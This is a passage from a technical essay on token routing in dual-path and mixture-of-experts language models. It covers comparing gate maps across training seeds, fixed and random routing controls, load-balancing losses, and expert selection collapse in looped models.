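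The published maps and overrides may not describe the same model. The caption of the layer-by-layer plot of both gates gives feed-forward widths of 4,864 for the deep path and 24,448 for the wide path, which are the widths of the 160M model with an even split and four loops. The 80M model, whose gates Frey and colleagues overrode, has widths of 1,600 and 11,392. If the caption is right, the small gates in the first five layers belong to the 160M model. Those small gates are one reason to suspect that a change in stream gain caused some of the damage from the even-split override, so that explanation needs checking on the 80M model.

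Similar benchmark scores across training runs don't imply similar routing maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained attention networks to give nearly the same outputs with different attention weights, and two dual-path models might also reach the same loss with different gates. Comparing the maps from the three-seed runs could settle this without new training, if the trained models still exist.

### Comparing maps across seeds

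Dual-path maps are easier to compare between training runs than maps of expert routing. Experts start out interchangeable, so expert 3 in one run need not correspond to expert 3 in another. Even within a single model, *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) has to match the experts of different layers before measuring how consistently the model routes tokens. The deep and wide paths differ by design, so a deep share of 0.6 has the same definition in every run.

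To compare two seeds, a researcher runs both models on the same unseen texts and records the deep share of every token in every layer. The rank correlation for each layer measures how similarly the two models order the tokens by deep share. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Ranks are better than raw values here because one model may have higher deep shares throughout even when both models rank the tokens in the same order.

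A high rank correlation can come from word class alone. Suppose half the tokens are symbols and half are words, and in both models every symbol has a higher deep share than every word. If the order within each class is unrelated between the models, the rank correlation is still 0.75. With three classes of equal size, separated the same way, it is 0.89. The comparison therefore needs a baseline that uses only the layer and the word class. One way to provide it is to subtract the average for each class in each layer from both maps, then correlate what remains.

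Agreement per token is easier to interpret. For each token, the researcher checks whether both models put it on the same side of the layer's median deep share. Unrelated maps would agree on about 50% of tokens. If the two seeds agree on 85%, but a rule based on layer and word class matches the second seed on 80%, then predicting the second seed from the first seed's map produces only a quarter fewer errors than using the rule. A rule that uses the vocabulary entry instead of word class is a stricter baseline because it also accounts for differences between individual symbols or words.

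Comparing layer 12 only with layer 12 may understate the agreement, since one model might do in layer 13 what another does in layer 12. Comparing models of different depth raises a similar problem. In the 16-layer models, the last two layers favor the deep path. A map of the 32-layer model could show whether this pattern appears in its final layers or at the same layer numbers as in the 16-layer models.

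Routes may differ somewhat between seeds because they can settle early in training. Gu and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model for 5,000 of its 400,000 steps, then allowed only the most common routes through its layers for the rest of training. With the top 500 routes, the model averaged 48.9% on eight tasks, about the same as the 48.7% it reached without restriction. With the top 10, it averaged 46.2%. If the useful routes are in place after 1.25% of training, the starting weights and the first texts may have a lasting influence on them. Dual-path gates all start at 0.5, but the paths they combine start from random weights.

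The design of the router matters as well as the seed. *Beyond Magnitude* (Xiros, Damianos and colleagues, 2026) tested a router that doesn't use the score of a token's vector directly, but compares it with the score of a running average of the layer's vectors. This removes much of what all tokens have in common. Its routes followed linguistic structure significantly more closely than those of a standard router, so how neatly a map separates words from punctuation depends partly on the scoring formula.

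If "=" is deep in one run and wide in another run with a different seed, each map may still be correct for its own model. The difference would count against a general explanation, such as that arithmetic requires repeated processing, because the second model worked without it. If only the class averages repeat across seeds, a reader can make general claims about punctuation but should treat an explanation of a single cell as applying to only one model.

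### Train models that can't choose

The second comparison is between learned gates and gates that follow a fixed rule from the start of training. The rest of the model can adapt to a rule that is present during training, but not to an override applied afterwards. The even-split override raised the loss by about 2.6 nats, but a model trained with an even split throughout might do nearly as well as one with learned gates.

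Four controls would separate the possible benefits of the learned gates:

| Control | What sets the gates | If it matches the learned gates |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | One pair of values for the whole model | Having two paths is enough |
| By layer | One learned pair for each layer | Differences between tokens add nothing |
| By token | A learned pair for each vocabulary entry in each layer | Context adds nothing |
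| Random | Values drawn by chance | It doesn't matter which tokens get which gates |

Frey and colleagues' tables include none of these. Their wide-only and loop-only models each remove one path and give its compute to the other, so they test whether having two paths helps, but not whether choosing between them for each token does. The dual-path model might outperform both by just as much with constant gates.

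The difference in parameter count would hardly affect the comparison. The learned gates use 24,608 parameters in a model of 483 million, and the table for the token control would hold about 1.6 million, or a third of a percent of the model. T-LoopFormer's router, which takes only the token and its position as input, works much like such a table.

Stream gain needs more careful control because capping it was enough to improve the dual-path model. A control with both gates fixed at 0.5 keeps the gain at 1, and could perform better or worse for that reason alone. The comparison would be cleaner if every model, including the one with learned gates, had the same gain and only the ratio differed.

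The controls would also need several seeds, because the differences are likely to be small. The dual-path model with the even split and four loops beat the wide-only one by 0.007 bits per byte on WikiText-103 at the 80M budget. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.003, three runs of each model give a standard error of about 0.0024 for the difference. A gap of 0.007 would then just pass the usual significance test, but a gap half that size would not. Based on the average training time Frey and colleagues report, three runs of each of the four controls would take about 12,300 GPU-hours, less than half of what their first 26 models took.

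If the control with gates set by layer performed as well as the model with learned gates, the effect claim could still be true, because shuffling the learned gates would still damage the model that had adapted to them. But the choices for individual tokens would have brought no overall benefit, which would be hard to reconcile with the idea that depth goes where it helps most.

### Fixed and random routes in other models

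Mixture-of-experts researchers have already tried several of these controls. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) replaced the router with a lookup table that assigns each vocabulary entry to one expert before training. This assignment, called a hash, never changes and ignores context. They trained models on Reddit discussions to compare it with Switch, a learned router that also sends each token to one expert.

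With 64 experts in one layer, the table did better than Switch, with a perplexity of 23.16 against 23.65, a difference of about 0.02 nats. With 128 experts, the gap was wider, at 22.89 for the table and 23.52 for Switch. With 16 experts in each of five layers, Switch did slightly better, at 23.00 against 23.21. In these models, learning where to send each token brought little or no benefit over a fixed rule.

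Which tokens shared an expert hardly mattered, as long as each token always went to the same one. A random table scored 23.22 (lower is better), almost as well as one designed to give the experts equal work. Grouping similar tokens together was worse, at 23.90, though uneven groups may explain part of that. A map of those groups would look more sensible than a map of the random table, even though the model using the random table predicted the text better.

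Assigning experts by position in the text scored 25.07, worse than the 24.90 of an ordinary model with less than a third of the parameters. Under this rule, the word "seven" goes to one expert when it is the fourth token and to another when it is the fifth, so no expert can specialize in it.

A lookup table can also produce a varied map. In *TR-HASH MoE 200M*, an online demonstration of a 16-layer model with hashed routes, each token uses different pairs of experts in different layers, but always the same pair in a given layer. Someone looking at one sentence could easily mistake this variation for a response to the text.

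Two other studies found that random routing does badly. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, tried choosing at random which tokens skip a layer, and report that this "significantly under-performs relative to vanilla transformers". Their learned router matched or beat ordinary transformers trained with the same compute, so it clearly did better than random routing. In their best design, every second layer processes only 12.5% of tokens, so a poor selection does a lot of harm. But random skipping treats the same word differently each time, so the result doesn't show whether a fixed table would have worked as well as the learned router.

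Gu and colleagues froze the routers of a 24-layer model at their random starting values and trained everything else. Perplexity was 16.14, compared with 12.91 for learned routers, a difference in loss of 0.22 nats. Average accuracy on the eight tasks was 45.1% with frozen routers and 47.5% with learned ones, although the frozen routers did better on one task by almost five points.

| Rule | Same route for the same token? | Result |
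|---|---|---|
| Random table (Roller and colleagues) | Always | Slightly better than learned |
| Position in the text (Roller and colleagues) | No | Worse than having no experts |
| Frozen random routers (Gu and colleagues) | Depends on context | Much worse than learned |
| Random skipping (Raposo and colleagues) | No | Worse than never skipping |

Consistency may explain much of this pattern. A frozen router always applies the same formula, but its input vectors keep changing during training, so a token can move from one expert to another. The table by Roller and colleagues avoids such changes. The studies also differ in how many layers have experts and how many experts each token uses, so we can't be certain that consistency is the whole explanation.

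A frozen random router would probably still sort tokens by word class, because similar vectors get similar scores whatever the formula. Gu and colleagues found that the routes in their trained models specialized in punctuation, names or verbs such as "said". It would be useful to know how much of this specialization the frozen routers reproduce. The same plot for a dual-path model with frozen random gates would show how much of that model's sorting by word class comes from learning to route.

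These results apply only partly to the dual-path model. Roller and colleagues suggest that learning to route matters more when there are few options, and this model has only two. An expert can also adapt to whatever tokens it gets, but training can't give the deep path the wide path's larger feed-forward network. A random table might therefore do more harm here than it did with 64 interchangeable experts.

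### Collapse and balancing

Learned expert routers have a tendency to collapse, which means sending most tokens to a few experts. An expert that gets slightly more tokens at the start improves faster, so the router favors it more, and the others get little chance to learn. To counter this, many designers add a balancing loss. Gu and colleagues give the usual formula:

balancing loss = α · N · (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

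where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four equally used experts and an α of 0.01, the loss is 0.010. If one expert gets 70% of the tokens and the others 10% each, with matching probabilities, it rises to 0.021. Training therefore pushes the router toward equal use, whether or not the tokens would benefit from it.

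In a model that routes by depth, a load-balancing penalty can make tokens appear to differ in how much computation they need. Suppose 90% of tokens would do just as well with one loop as with three. A strongly balanced router would still send about a third of all tokens through three loops, and someone reading the map might conclude that those tokens were hard. Both versions of Mixture-of-Recursions carry this risk, one through balancing and the other through fixed quotas.

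Capacity limits can distort a map in another way. In token-choice routing, an expert may accept only a set number of tokens and drop the rest. Raposo and colleagues note that priority often goes to tokens that come earlier in the sequence or batch. A later token can therefore miss the expert the router scored highest for it, and the map would show the effect of token order.

Frey and colleagues describe no balancing loss for the dual-path gates and report that the gates don't collapse. Both paths always run, so neither has to be selected before it can learn, though an early preference could still reinforce itself where it pushes a gate close to zero. Weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at each step, also affects the gates, because Frey and colleagues exempt only the embeddings and normalization layers. When the gate weights are zero, both gates equal 0.5, so weight decay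 gently pulls every token toward an even split.

### The same experts on every loop

Looped models with experts, which run a stack of mixture-of-experts layers several times, can have a different kind of collapse. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that if all the loops share one router in each layer, the router picks nearly the same experts in every loop. The paper calls this expert selection collapse and considers it one reason why earlier models of this kind stopped at two loops. The other reason it gives is that updates pile up over the loops and make training unstable.

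LOOM gives each loop its own routers but shares the experts across loops. It also shrinks each update, mixes the original token embedding back in before each new loop, and carries forward a running average of earlier attention outputs. In a nine-loop model with about 350 million parameters, replacing the separate routers with shared ones raised perplexity from 18.62 to 19.83 (a 0.06-nat increase in loss) about halfway through training.

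Another experiment shows why variety in the experts chosen across loops could matter. He and colleagues kept compute roughly constant by using fewer experts per loop as they added loops. Going from two loops with 12 experts each to five loops with 4 each lowered perplexity from 17.37 to 16.54. With five loops, a token could use up to 20 of the 80 experts in a layer, but only 4 if expert selection collapsed and every loop picked the same ones.

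The evidence for the collapse itself is less direct. He and colleagues compared the experts' loads, meaning how much each expert was used over all tokens, and found them more similar between loops when the loops shared routers than when they had separate ones. But the loads can be equal even if the loops send the same tokens to different experts. Suppose one loop sends all commas to expert A and all verbs to expert B, and the next loop does the reverse. If there are as many commas as verbs, the loads are identical although every token has changed experts. Balancing makes this problem worse because it pushes all loads toward the same value, and LOOM does this with a balancing bias, an adjustment to the routers' scores.

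A better measure is how many experts each token has in common between two loops. In the nine-loop model, the router picks 6 of 30 experts for each token, besides two that every token uses. Two random sets of six would share 1.2 experts on average. An overlap close to 6 would confirm the collapse, and a map of the expert choices would then show nearly the same row for every loop. The router may have received similar vectors each time, so the repeated choices wouldn't mean that the token needed those experts nine times.

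The advantage of separate routers also doesn't show that they choose experts well. In their ablation, He and colleagues didn't test a fixed table that assigns each token different experts on each loop. If such a table lowered perplexity as much as the separate routers did, the benefit would come from using more experts, not from learning which ones a token needs.
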